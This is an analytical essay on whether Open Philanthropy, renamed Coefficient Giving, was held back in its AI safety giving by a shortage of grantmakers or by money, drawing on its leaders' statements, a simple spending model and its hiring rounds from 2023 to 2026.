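# Was AI safety philanthropy limited by grantmakers or by money? Open Philanthropy's capacity claim after 2022

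## How AI safety grants are made and what limits them

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the work of preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its grantmakers find and investigate possible grants, then recommend them to the donors who supply the money. Since 2023 its leaders have said that a shortage of grantmakers limited their AI safety giving more than a shortage of money did. If they are right, each extra grantmaker lets the organization direct money to AI safety that would otherwise sit in an account. But the limit may instead have been something else, such as the quality of available projects or how strongly the leaders believed that powerful AI was close.

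### The donors and the teams

Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that when the couple began to think seriously about giving, they found no infrastructure for people with a lot of money and no fixed cause. Instead of hiring foundation staff, they began a separate project with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The project grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It still serves Good Ventures as what Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* calls "outsourced foundation staff". This makes the capacity claim initially plausible, since a donor without staff cannot easily work around an adviser who is short of time.

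Other donors supply a growing share. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November 2025, it also turned its programme areas into funds open to other donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

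The AI work is part of the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) division, which also covers biosecurity and was called "Longtermism" until 2023. Emily Oehlsen has led the division since early 2025. Its technical AI safety team funds research on making AI systems safe, and made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025. The AI governance and policy team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, supports work on the laws, norms and institutions that govern advanced AI. It directed over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from spring 2026. A capacity-building team funds training programmes and other routes into the field.

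Claire Zabel, who ran capacity building from 2018 to 2024, started a fourth team in 2025. It looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI (AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives within a few years. It relies less on grants than the other teams do, and may also incubate a project itself or work with a company.

### From first contact to renewal

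Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages as of April 2026, shortly before the organisation cut back its approvals. In the first, "strong interest", a grantmaker talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. The note takes little time to write, and an early no saves weeks of work on a grant that nobody would approve. Grantmakers often skip this stage for proposals that arrive through an open call and for renewals of about the same size as the last grant.

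The investigation comes next, and it takes most of the grantmaker's time. Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity in the same division, described one in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026). ERA, which had already hosted fellows in AI and in biosecurity, proposed a new fellowship on the overlap between the two. Bakerlee tested ERA's assumption that the area was short of talent, asked colleagues about ERA's track record, considered how the programme might do harm, requested more information and suggested changes to its structure. Slightly less than two months passed between the proposal and the grant. Coefficient Giving says that a grant typically takes one to three months, with about 20 hours of work for the applicant, and that complex or multi-year commitments take four to six months.

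A two-month grant investigation takes much less than two months of one person's work, because Bakerlee may be working on six to twelve grants at once. In the same piece, Trevor Levin, a grantmaker on the governance team, described a typical Tuesday that included an hour-long call with an applicant for a large grant, a couple of hours of email, a talk with another funder about a joint investigation, a call with an existing grantee about what would count as success, and two hours finishing a write-up. Levin tries to work out early which piece of evidence would be most likely to change the decision and get that first, sometimes from a fifteen-minute call with an expert. Much of the time that investigations could save would come from deciding what not to check.

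The finished write-up goes to the grantmaker's manager and to senior leadership for "conditional approval". This usually takes a week or two and requires no further work from the applicant, but it takes up the time of the few people who can approve grants. It also adds to the grantmaker's work, since part of Levin's two hours of writing went into explaining the reasoning to people who had not followed the case.

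Formal approval is mostly legal and administrative. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of the organisation's staff work for entities that do not make grants. They send a recommendation to a body that does, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account run by an outside institution). That body carries out due diligence and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have ended in payment. In 2024 the median wait at this stage was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad. A separate grants team handles the paperwork, so a slow payment is poor evidence of a shortage of grantmakers.

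After paying a grant, the grantmaker commonly checks in every six months, by telephone or with a form. When the grant nears its end, the grantmaker investigates an eligible grantee again. This investigation concentrates on progress since the last one and can be faster. Renewals take up more staff time as a portfolio grows, because every organisation that a team starts to support will probably return to the same people within a few years.

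### Responsive and active grantmaking

ERA's fellowship was funded through responsive grantmaking, in which an applicant sends a proposal and a grantmaker judges it. Funders often invite such proposals through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call on stated subjects. Active grantmaking starts from a gap, and Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) broke it into three steps: work out what project would fill the gap, find a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. Muehlhauser said he did this because funders receive no promising applications for most of the things they would like to see. His examples included software to detect the theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and technology for verifying international AI treaties.

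Abbey Chaver, a former product manager who now works on AI security for the governance team, expected the job to be mainly evaluation. Chaver's first project, however, was to list the lines of security research that seemed most necessary and estimate how many people worked on each. Since then Chaver has tried to fill the largest gaps, splitting time about equally between meetings, research and writing. In some of the meetings, Chaver tries to persuade people with the right background to become founders, and the work leads to a grant only if someone agrees.

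Active grantmaking can be quick. Bakerlee once asked a contact whether anyone interesting had attended a recent event and heard about a master's graduate in Europe. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of support so that the graduate could move into biosecurity. But the grant was small, so the staff time per dollar may still have been high. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that creating new grantees takes "far more staff capacity per dollar moved" than handling renewals or incoming proposals. The governance team had closed a request for proposals to free up time for this work. Berger agreed in the letter that it takes more staff time per dollar, but argued that new organisations can make up for this later, when they have grown enough to absorb larger grants.

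### Three limits on spending

AI safety grantmaking depends on money, projects good enough to support, and staff time. The binding constraint is the one whose increase would raise spending if the other two stayed fixed.

"Good enough" means above the funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant must offer. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, the organisation sets its bar for global health at about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar spent. One unit is the gain from giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Grants against AI risk are harder to quantify this way, and for those the organisation relies more on ranking.

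Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) how it set its funding bar after the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of AI safety. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the lists, divided the result into tiers and told grantmakers to approve anything as good as the fourth tier. They could approve fifth-tier grants only under conditions, one of which was that the investigation would not take too long, so the bar already took staff time into account.

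A simple model puts the three limits together. Spending in a year equals the smallest of these amounts:

- the money available;
- the total cost of the projects above the funding bar;
- the number of grantmakers × grants per grantmaker × the average grant.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a funder has $500 million to give and that projects above its bar could use $400 million. It employs ten grantmakers, who each complete 20 grants a year at an average of $1 million, so the staff can grant $200 million a year. (The technical team's actual average in 2025 was a little under $800,000 per grant.) Neither another $100 million from the donor nor another dozen excellent proposals would increase the amount granted. The table shows which changes would increase it.

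| Invented case | Grantmakers | Grants each | Average grant | Staff limit | Spending | Dollars per grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | $1 million | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million |
| Five more grantmakers | 15 | 20 | $1 million | $300 million | $300 million | $20 million |
| Quicker investigations | 10 | 30 | $1 million | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
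| Larger grants | 10 | 20 | $1.5 million | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| All three changes | 15 | 30 | $1.5 million | $675 million | $400 million | about $27 million |

Hiring more grantmakers, processing grants faster and making larger grants would each raise spending by $100 million, and the last two need no new staff. With all three changes, the staff could handle $675 million, but the funder would run out of good projects at $400 million. A sixteenth grantmaker who only judged proposals would not raise that limit.

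This gives a test of the leaders' claim. If "capacity" means headcount, spending should rise after hiring, and dollars per grantmaker (annual commitments divided by the number of grantmaking staff) should stay roughly level. If dollars per grantmaker rise steeply, most of the growth came from faster or larger grants, and something other than hiring has to explain why the funder began to make them. Such a result would show that the funder could ease the shortage without recruiting, though it would not prove that staff had time to spare. It would also raise the question of why the funder had not eased the shortage earlier.

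Scott Alexander, a writer who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, pressed this point in the comments on Muehlhauser's 2026 post. Muehlhauser had written that one missing grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars idle for another year. Alexander replied that he could name five established organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million, using common sense and without a long inquiry. In the model's terms, he was asking why funders don't simply raise the average grant.

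Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good grantee may still be short of money. It may want money from other funders, who have less to give. Its extra spending may do some good but fall below the funding bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when the team has no time to evaluate it again. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has time to investigate. Only the last two reasons come from a shortage of staff time. The second comes from the funding bar, so hiring more staff would not remove it unless the bar moved.

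The model's main simplification is that it treats the bar as fixed. Coefficient Giving expects the bar to fall when there is more money to allocate and to rise when better opportunities appear, so more money raises both limits. Grantmakers also raise the second limit when they create a new organisation.

The test can also mislead for other reasons. New staff who spend their first year looking for founders will temporarily lower dollars per grantmaker, even if the shortage of grantmakers was real. Muehlhauser expected most of the time gained from the 2026 hiring round to go into strategy and active grantmaking, at least on the governance team. Muehlhauser's team can also take on only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced staff to supervise them. Long grants raise dollars per grantmaker, because the full commitment counts in the year the funder makes it. In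 Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Oehlsen described a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Spread evenly, that is less than $23 million a year.

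## What the funder's leaders said about staff capacity, 2023–2026

### The argument before 2022

Open Philanthropy was giving away less than its donors wanted well before it had a large AI programme. In 2014 Good Ventures gave about $8 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations and $15 million to GiveWell's top charities, but hoped to reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, Karnofsky (2015) acknowledged that a small staff could not recommend much more at the current level of due diligence, but thought the same staff could recommend "a lot more" if they investigated less or found other people to regrant the money.

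He decided against both for the time being. More grants would mean more work, because grantees want to know their chances of renewal and outsiders judge a funder by what it supports. He also didn't regard his staff's gut instincts as a special strength. He preferred to spend a few years choosing causes and hiring people he could trust to work with little oversight. He imagined that about 20 programme officers might eventually each recommend tens of millions of dollars a year.

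Open Philanthropy was still hiring with that long horizon in mind in March 2018. In Karnofsky's *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, a reader asked whether the aim of hiring was to make better grants within a couple of years or to have a strong team several years later. The answer was "more the latter than the former".

The 2023 claim that staff capacity limited giving was not new. Karnofsky had made it in 2015, but he was writing about all of the organisation's causes and presented the limit as a downside of a choice he could have made differently. In Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, Berger recalled that the early AI work was held back by "a lack of talent and strategic clarity". More grantmakers could only partly have solved those problems.

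### One person for technical research

In 2023 many people in the field were saying that money for AI safety had become very tight. Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer in charge of technical grants, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum shortly before the organisation opened a large hiring round on 29 September. She said Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but all three of its AI teams were "quite understaffed" and hers was the worst off. She said she was "the only person who is primarily focused on funding technical research".

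Cotra said that after she started making grants in late 2022, she spent months on applicants who had lost funding in FTX's collapse, most of them academics. Renewals and referrals then took up much of her time. She said she held back an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications.

Cotra applied a higher bar to funding someone to start a new research organisation than to funding the same person's training. Open Philanthropy had not had the "senior staff bandwidth" to settle a policy on grants for new organisations, so staff had to think through each proposal from scratch, which took up more of their already limited time.

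In a recruitment post in mid-October, she described what a well-staffed team would do. It would know the most promising 5–30% of grantees and potential grantees, hear about most of the new ones, seriously consider a large share of them, and check afterwards what the big grants had achieved. Her own team fell far short of this. Her first programme associate had joined the week before, while the division's other main grantmaking teams had five to eight people each. She had recommended about $25 million so far that year and thought that technical giving could "pretty readily double or more" with extra capacity.

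Cotra added in a footnote that technical giving was considerably larger in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, although fewer people worked on it than in 2015–2021. Karnofsky had handled the bigger grants himself for a while before she took over. Her backlog could still have been real, since far more technical people had become interested in AI safety. But headcount alone cannot have set the level of giving, because a smaller staff had given away more money.

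Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) took questions from possible applicants that same month in *AMA*, where one reader asked why Open Philanthropy had not recruited for these teams earlier. Muehlhauser replied on 21 October that the original grantmakers on the technical side had left for more direct work, and that it was hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants instead of doing research.

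Muehlhauser had led the governance team's grantmaking since about 2019, but for several years he was unsure of the strategy and did not want to recruit people into jobs that might disappear when it changed. "In retrospect, this was a mistake," he wrote, and he wished he had started expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. By the time of the thread, he and his colleagues were turning down opportunities "for lack of bandwidth constantly". By his account, the shortage of governance grantmakers resulted from earlier doubt about what to fund.

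### Berger's admission and the replies to critics

Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023. The following March, he made the same complaint on behalf of the whole organisation, writing in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that "we've hired too slowly" for the work on global catastrophic risks (Berger 2024). Grantmaking in that division had grown several times as fast as its programme staff, so Open Philanthropy had not been "staffed to take advantage of all of the opportunities" that appeared as concern about AI spread.

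He hoped that the year's recruits would bring basic capacity in line with the opportunities. He also worried that hiring might by default "skew too far towards relatively junior staff", and he planned to look for more experienced people. He had already nearly missed Howie Lempel, an early employee who returned as interim head of the division. Lempel came to his attention only because Muehlhauser heard that Lempel was thinking about his next job.

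Berger attributed what Open Philanthropy had missed to hiring, but he did not treat staff as the only limit. He aimed to roughly double the division's spending over the next few years, but only "if we can find sufficiently cost-effective opportunities", and he kept the higher funding bar the organisation had adopted after FTX's collapse.

One forum reader thought the plan might be "wildly conservative". The reader estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most about $150 million on AI risk in the previous year. Doubling that would use less than 2% a year of a fortune the reader estimated at more than $20 billion, at a time when many forecasters expected transformative AI within ten years.

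Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, gave the bluntest version of the capacity claim so far in his reply: "the main reason is lack of staff capacity!" He wrote it some time between 27 March 2024, when Berger's review appeared, and the following winter. He qualified the claim with "at least for now", said that the AI teams were still not finding enough qualified candidates, and asked readers who wanted faster growth to encourage people to apply. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that the funder could also give away more dollars per hour of staff time, an option Karnofsky had considered in 2015.

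Peter Favaloro, who was building a second group of technical grantmakers to add to Cotra's work, replied to another critic on the forum, probably late in 2024. He agreed that technical grants had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", which he said was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he added in brackets that the team had looked for what it was missing and was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent grants were ready to make. He also promised an open call within a few months, and the team released one early in 2025.

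This aside is more informative than most of the longer statements because the team had looked for the projects that a shortage of evaluators should have left unfunded. If there had been many, any competent new evaluator could have raised spending at once. The small number suggests that the team had to draw out proposals, by advertising or talking to researchers, before there was much more to evaluate. That also takes staff time, though of a different kind. The search may have missed projects too, since researchers had no general open call to answer and Cotra had lacked the time to get to know academics who might work on safety.

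Muehlhauser did not attribute every shortfall in spending to limited staff capacity. Around the turn of 2025, writing again as lukeprog, he replied to critics who had suggested that Good Ventures' preferences discouraged AI policy groups on the political right. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available from the funders he advised, but that his team had found only a few strong opportunities "despite years of searching".

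### Senior time, then founders

By autumn 2025, the limited time of the people who approved grants had become a separate constraint. A grantmaker on the governance team said these approvers were "very capacity-constrained", which was part of the reason Open Philanthropy was advertising for senior generalists. Junior staff also spent longer on each investigation than they might have liked, so that a senior colleague could decide without asking for more information. Another junior grantmaker would therefore have shortened the queue for investigation but also added to the queue for approval.

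Berger returned to staff capacity in Coefficient Giving's annual letter of 12 March 2026. He thought the technical team had recovered from the slow start he had discussed in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025). But larger grants to existing organisations and the creation of new ones were competing for "scarce grantmaker time". He warned that if the teams put new organisations first, AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He did not see the main donor, Good Ventures, as the obstacle, because it was "eager to accelerate their giving".

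Berger was also short of people who could think about strategy. Cotra and two other long-serving researchers who studied large questions about AI had left during 2025. Berger was glad that outside groups now did such research, but said he increasingly needed people on staff who could turn it into grant plans. Some of the candidates he wanted could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and thought that safety work there might do as much good.

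In May 2026, Muehlhauser extended the claim to the whole field, in which dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most of that money was "bottlenecked on a tiny number of grant and investment advisors" who could vet projects or recruit founders for new ones. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

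He also expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. Roughly ten weeks earlier, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise much, though he hoped it would. Ten weeks is too short to recruit and train enough grantmakers to account for the change in outlook.

Julian Hazell, who had recently left the governance team, said that funders needed relatively senior people with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser, posting in the comments as lukeprog, replied that this was true of some roles, but that generalist posts often suited people straight from university. As evidence he named four people, including Hazell, whom he had hired early in their careers and who had moved large sums within 18 months. He still kept a high bar for recruits, partly because managers' time was "also scarce", and hiring rounds often ended with too few applicants who met it.

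In the latest statement, Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post on scaling up, Oehlsen called staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact". She is identifiable as the author because she wrote that she had led the funder's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking for 18 months. She particularly wanted experienced people who could "set strategy and build new programs". The word "impact" was a reasonable choice, since the amount of money was already growing very fast. In August alone the division had committed slightly more to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding than in all of 2025.

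What the leaders meant by "capacity" changed over these three years, but the shortages they described overlapped. In 2023 Cotra needed almost any help with evaluation, though she was already complaining of too little senior time, and Muehlhauser was already finding technical people hard to recruit. Berger asked for senior staff before Favaloro described a shortage of technical staff.

The clearest change was in what the leaders said about new organisations. Cotra gave the lack of staff as a reason to be wary of funding them. By May 2026, Muehlhauser wanted more staff partly to help create them, and he said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his colleagues had moved towards this work "as our AI timelines shorten". At least some of the later demand for grantmakers therefore came from a change in beliefs about AI, because a funder that expects powerful AI soon has less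 time to wait for founders to come forward and needs staff to find them.

### How much the testimony is worth

Unlike outsiders, these people could see the proposals that nobody had time to read, and Cotra could say exactly why she had not opened a call for proposals. Hazell gave similar evidence after leaving Coefficient Giving for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, in spring 2026. He said he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected outright or left waiting too long, mostly because there were too few grantmakers. He was no longer hiring for Coefficient Giving, although he still urged readers to consider grantmaking as a career.

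The funder also kept making the claim through changes in leadership. Karnofsky had stopped approving grants by October 2023, and Oehlsen has since replaced Lempel as head of the division. But Muehlhauser made three of the nine main statements between 2023 and 2026, and the speakers worked together and presumably learned much of what they knew from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine separate observations would be.

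Recruitment is a more obvious source of bias. Three of the nine statements appeared in material addressed to possible applicants: Cotra's October post, Muehlhauser's answer in the question session and his 2026 appeal. But all nine mention hiring, including those in the annual reviews and the replies to critics. Someone trying to fill a post has a reason to stress how much difference one more person would make, as Muehlhauser did with his figure of $30 million in the first year. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the money colleagues could have moved by working faster or making larger grants.

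The replies to critics have their own bias, because a lack of staff is a more comfortable explanation for low spending than weak proposals or a failure to see how fast AI was advancing. But Muehlhauser and Berger both blamed their own decisions, and Favaloro volunteered a fact that did not help his case. People who only wanted a convenient excuse would be unlikely to do that.

The leaders' statements are most reliable on what they saw directly, such as delayed decisions and declined proposals. Whether staff capacity was "the main reason" is harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened if the same staff had worked differently. Berger came close to considering this in the 2024 review. He attributed a delay of two and a half years in Open Philanthropy's work on lead poisoning to excessive caution, because staff had repeatedly waited for more information, and he drew a "general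 lesson" about acting sooner on the best opportunities. A few paragraphs later, he attributed missed opportunities in catastrophic risks to slow hiring.

In 2026, Oehlsen argued that her division's shorter investigations and larger grants let each grantmaker do much more but would not be enough for its plans. Staff time may well have been what limited spending both when Cotra was recommending $25 million a year and when the division was on course for more than $1 billion. But a staff shortage that lasted the whole time cannot explain why spending rose so much.

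## The hiring rounds and what they produced

In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 posts in the GCR division at once but warned applicants that it might not fill them all. Several teams had already been recruiting, some privately, so the round was less abrupt than it looked to outsiders. In the question session with Cotra and colleagues, Muehlhauser explained that the teams had merged their searches because many applicants might suit more than one team.

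The round opened on 29 September, and Open Philanthropy later moved the deadline from 9 to 27 November. Philip Zealley of the recruiting team said the work tests and interviews often took two to three months, so someone who applied near the deadline could expect an offer in early 2024. New hires might also have to give notice at another job, and a typical grant took one to three months, so few of them can have completed a first grant before the spring.

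Berger reported that the whole organisation grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. That figure covers every cause as well as operations and fundraising, so it is a poor guide to AI hiring. The technical team grew very little.

### Technical grantmakers

Cotra began recruiting privately in early 2023, soon after she moved from research into grantmaking. The search led to one hire, Max Nadeau, who had researched the robustness and inner workings of AI models. He started in October, more than six months after the search began, and by then Cotra had joined the public hiring round.

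That round offered generalist posts in making grants or analysing which research deserved funding. It also offered specialist posts in subfields such as interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Open Philanthropy set no minimum years of experience for either. It wanted people who were comfortable in technical conversations with researchers and could argue for and against a line of research as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. It also sought an operations associate to help the existing grantmakers make more grants.

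On 20 October the technical posts had 53 applicants between them, about half as many as the governance posts. More people probably applied near the deadline. But Eli Rose, who worked on capacity building, said in the question session that he expected far fewer applicants than AI companies would attract for similar safety jobs.

During 2024 Open Philanthropy also looked for a senior leader for its technical work but did not find one. Favaloro, who already worked there, built a new team instead. His background was in economics. An earlier staff profile, Open Philanthropy's *Peter Favaloro*, lists research on public goods, a job analysing currency markets at the investment firm Bridgewater, and work on choosing new causes for the funder. By the time he described the team on the forum, he had hired "some great junior grantmakers".

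One early member was Jake Mendel, previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. After about a year on the team, he published *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* to attract applicants to the next round. The team issued its promised open call within months of forming.

Favaloro's success is evidence against the view that only a recognised technical expert could have led this work. Open Philanthropy might have saved much of a year by appointing him first. But his colleagues had seen him work, which must have made it easier to trust him with a large budget than to trust an outsider with the same CV.

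A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that Good Ventures was probably underfunding technical safety, partly because hiring had been difficult for several years, "though they've hired recently".

The team grew little despite those hires, partly because people left, including Cotra. It had two full-time staff in autumn 2023 and three grantmakers two years later, after a public round, a senior search and Favaloro's recruitment. Coefficient Giving's advert for the autumn 2025 round, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, gives the 2025 figure and lists three levels of seniority. The lowest was for people with roughly six months to two years of relevant experience, which could include a research master's degree or a mentorship programme. The highest usually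 required at least five years, or two years plus six in another profession.

Applications closed on 24 November 2025. The team planned a paid work test of six to eight hours around the new year, then interviews, and hoped to make offers in February 2026. A recruit who accepted at once could have been investigating grants by the spring.

The team has since also begun taking on junior grantmakers through MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. These fellows help to lead investigations and have about as much freedom as a new employee. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists the grantmakers Mendel and Nadeau, a chief of staff and an operations associate as mentors. Part of the team's growth has therefore been in staff who free up grantmakers' time.

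### Governance grantmakers

Muehlhauser's private rounds went better than Cotra's. By October 2023 they had brought in Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell. Hazell came straight from graduate school. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he recalled that he took the job because it was the only AI safety job open to him at the time, he liked the people, and he was running out of savings.

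In the public round, the governance team wanted generalists, a specialist in technical tools for governing AI, and someone to lead its work on American policy advocacy. The generalist post did not formally require a degree or previous experience. The more demanding advocacy post involved working out a strategy, probably directing $10–30 million in the first year, and later recruiting a team. One profile of an ideal candidate was a "seasoned policy professional" with years in Washington and a record of influential policy changes. The salary was about $144,000.

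At least some of the governance team's junior recruits turned out well. In 2026 Muehlhauser praised four early-career hires: Levin, Hazell, Nick and Catherine (he gave only first names). His October 2023 list of recent recruits did not include Nick or Catherine, so they probably joined through the public round or later.

The team kept looking for more senior people. Coefficient Giving advertised separately for a *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, to work on the policies AI companies use to manage dangerous capabilities, known as safety frameworks. Candidates for Senior Program Officer generally needed at least five years of highly relevant experience.

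The spring 2026 round covered ten or more posts on five teams, but none on the technical team. The governance team had the longest list: generalists, specialists in American policy, a China specialist fluent in Mandarin, an information security specialist and a chief of staff. Coefficient Giving set a deadline of 17 May and said in its announcement that most posts did not need deep technical expertise. Muehlhauser then announced an extension to 24 May because of "insufficient applications".

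By late June the organisation was sending out rejections. According to one that a commenter posted under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on 25 June, it had received more than 1,500 applications. If the process again took two to three months, successful applicants would have received offers in July or August. These new hires could have had little involvement in the division's very large commitments in August, though technical recruits from the previous round might have been involved.

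The table compares starting pay and requirements for the grantmaking posts. The 2023 figures are based on governance staff working remotely and technical staff living in the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Round | Levels | Experience asked for | Starting pay | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023, governance | Associate and senior associate | No formal minimum; some work in the field preferred | $116,000–$144,000 | 27 November 2023 |
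| Autumn 2023, technical | Associate and senior associate | No number of years stated | $149,000–$189,000 | 27 November 2023 |
| Autumn 2025, technical | Senior associate to senior programme officer | From about six months to five years or more | $126,000–$287,000 | 24 November 2025 |
| Spring 2026, governance and other teams | Senior associate to senior programme officer | Familiarity with the field; extra for specialists | $152,000–$319,500 | 24 May 2026 |

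Some recruits later changed teams. Open Philanthropy ran another hiring round for Rose's capacity-building team, whose new staff could support the technical and governance teams and might later transfer to them.

### Why posts stayed empty

In 2023 Rose told a forum reader that he had seen hiring rounds end with no hire, and that in others his team would have hired nobody without its top one to three candidates. The reader had assumed that so many strong people would apply that the best few would be nearly interchangeable. Muehlhauser, who had run about four rounds, described his own in much the same way as Rose.

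One reason is that the people who could do the job well are usually busy. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* describes the ability to see what the AI safety field lacks as rare, and most common among people who have thought about the field for a long time. These people tend to hold influential jobs already and seldom want to leave them.

Grantmaking also has drawbacks for people who enjoy research. Hazell warned that grantmakers rarely spend months on a single question and publish little that their peers could credit them for. Nadeau had the same concern when deciding whether to join. Two weeks into the job, he publicly asked Cotra what it offered that a research career did not. Cotra answered that her years at Open Philanthropy had probably made her better known among AI companies, policymakers and even academics than graduate school would have. But she conceded that staff had to make their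 own career path.

Pay made technical recruitment harder. In 2023 Linch, a forum commenter who had applied to Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AI safety researchers at other nonprofits earned between about $100,000 and $400,000, and that even the Bay Area's transit police could earn $203,000. Zealley replied that Open Philanthropy aimed to pay at the 75th percentile in a survey of large foundations. It did not want pay to be the main reason people joined or left, and it did not try to match technology companies. But he accepted the comparison with other safety nonprofits. Open Philanthropy had already raised its advertised technical salaries somewhat and was planning a separate pay scale for technical staff.

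Salaries did rise later. In spring 2026 the range for senior associates started about $25,000 above the technical team's range of six months earlier, although the new posts were mostly non-technical. But the funder could probably have afforded to go further. If Muehlhauser was right that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, the highest salary in the autumn 2025 advert was less than 1% of that, and doubling it would have cost little compared with leaving the money unspent. A doubled salary might have won over people who were choosing between grantmaking and a research nonprofit, though it would not have matched the millions that some candidates could earn at AI companies. Muehlhauser has said that when a strong candidate declines an offer, the team often hires one fewer grantmaker because there is no acceptable runner-up.

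The shortage of managers also limited junior hiring. Robi Rahman, a forum commenter, told Muehlhauser that he should hire more managers. The spring 2026 round was partly an attempt to do so, since the governance team's chief of staff would manage grantmakers and run whole hiring rounds. But experienced people were the hardest to recruit, so each unfilled senior position probably kept some junior ones unfilled.

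Hazell suspected that caution about money slowed hiring further. A research organisation can review a new researcher's work before anyone relies on it, but a grantmaker's bad decision can cost millions, and a busy manager may not have time to find the mistake. Funders are slow to hire grantmakers and to let them work independently for this reason, which helps explain why Favaloro was a safer choice than his CV suggests.

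### Who the adverts were for

The same discussion led to a dispute over whether Coefficient Giving was misleading applicants. Hazell's remark about six or more years of experience concerned people who could manage others, set strategy and build teams. Scott Alexander took it to mean that grantmakers in general needed such experience. He wrote on 17 May 2026 that, if so, the organisation should state this in its adverts. Otherwise "thousands of very smart people" would work hard on applications only to learn that it wanted none of them. For this reason, he had stopped urging friends to apply.

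Muehlhauser replied that people straight out of university could fill many of the generalist posts. Hazell explained that he had not meant every grantmaker had to be senior, which would have been odd given his own route into the job. He still thought senior people were much scarcer, but in his experience of hiring, many bright applicants who wanted to do good lacked other traits he considered important, such as the ability to spot gaps in the field and good judgement about people.

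The adverts mostly support Hazell and Muehlhauser. Six months of relevant experience could be enough for the lowest technical post in 2025, and the spring 2026 advert did not require a specific number of years' experience for generalists. Alexander was wrong about the requirement if he meant it to apply to every post, but he was right about the waste. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* told people who were unsure whether they were qualified, "we strongly encourage you to apply", but it did not tell them how poor their chances were. With 1,500 applications for ten or more posts, there may have been around 100 applicants for each.

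The application process angered some applicants. An anonymous commenter described it as a "humiliation ritual" in which organisations complain that too few people work on AI safety and then reject people because too many applied. The commenter suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, and doubted that any post had attracted fewer than ten qualified people. The commenter also considered it a status game to leave urgent jobs open because candidates lacked a subjective "fit".

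A more ordinary possible explanation for the extension is timing. Muehlhauser announced it on 13 May, four days before the original deadline, and Rose had said in 2023 that many people apply right at the end. The count could have been low when Muehlhauser wrote and above 1,500 a few weeks later. He may also have been worried that too few applications were strong, in which case "insufficient applications" was a poor choice of words.

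The charge of favouritism is harder to assess. Zealley said in 2023 that only a minority of hires came through referrals or networking and that the process gave a lot of weight to anonymous work tests. But in September 2026 a commenter, Jenna Parr, wrote that all four of Muehlhauser's early-career examples had studied at Harvard or Oxford. That is compatible with anonymous tests, but it makes the four weak evidence for what an ordinary recent graduate can expect.

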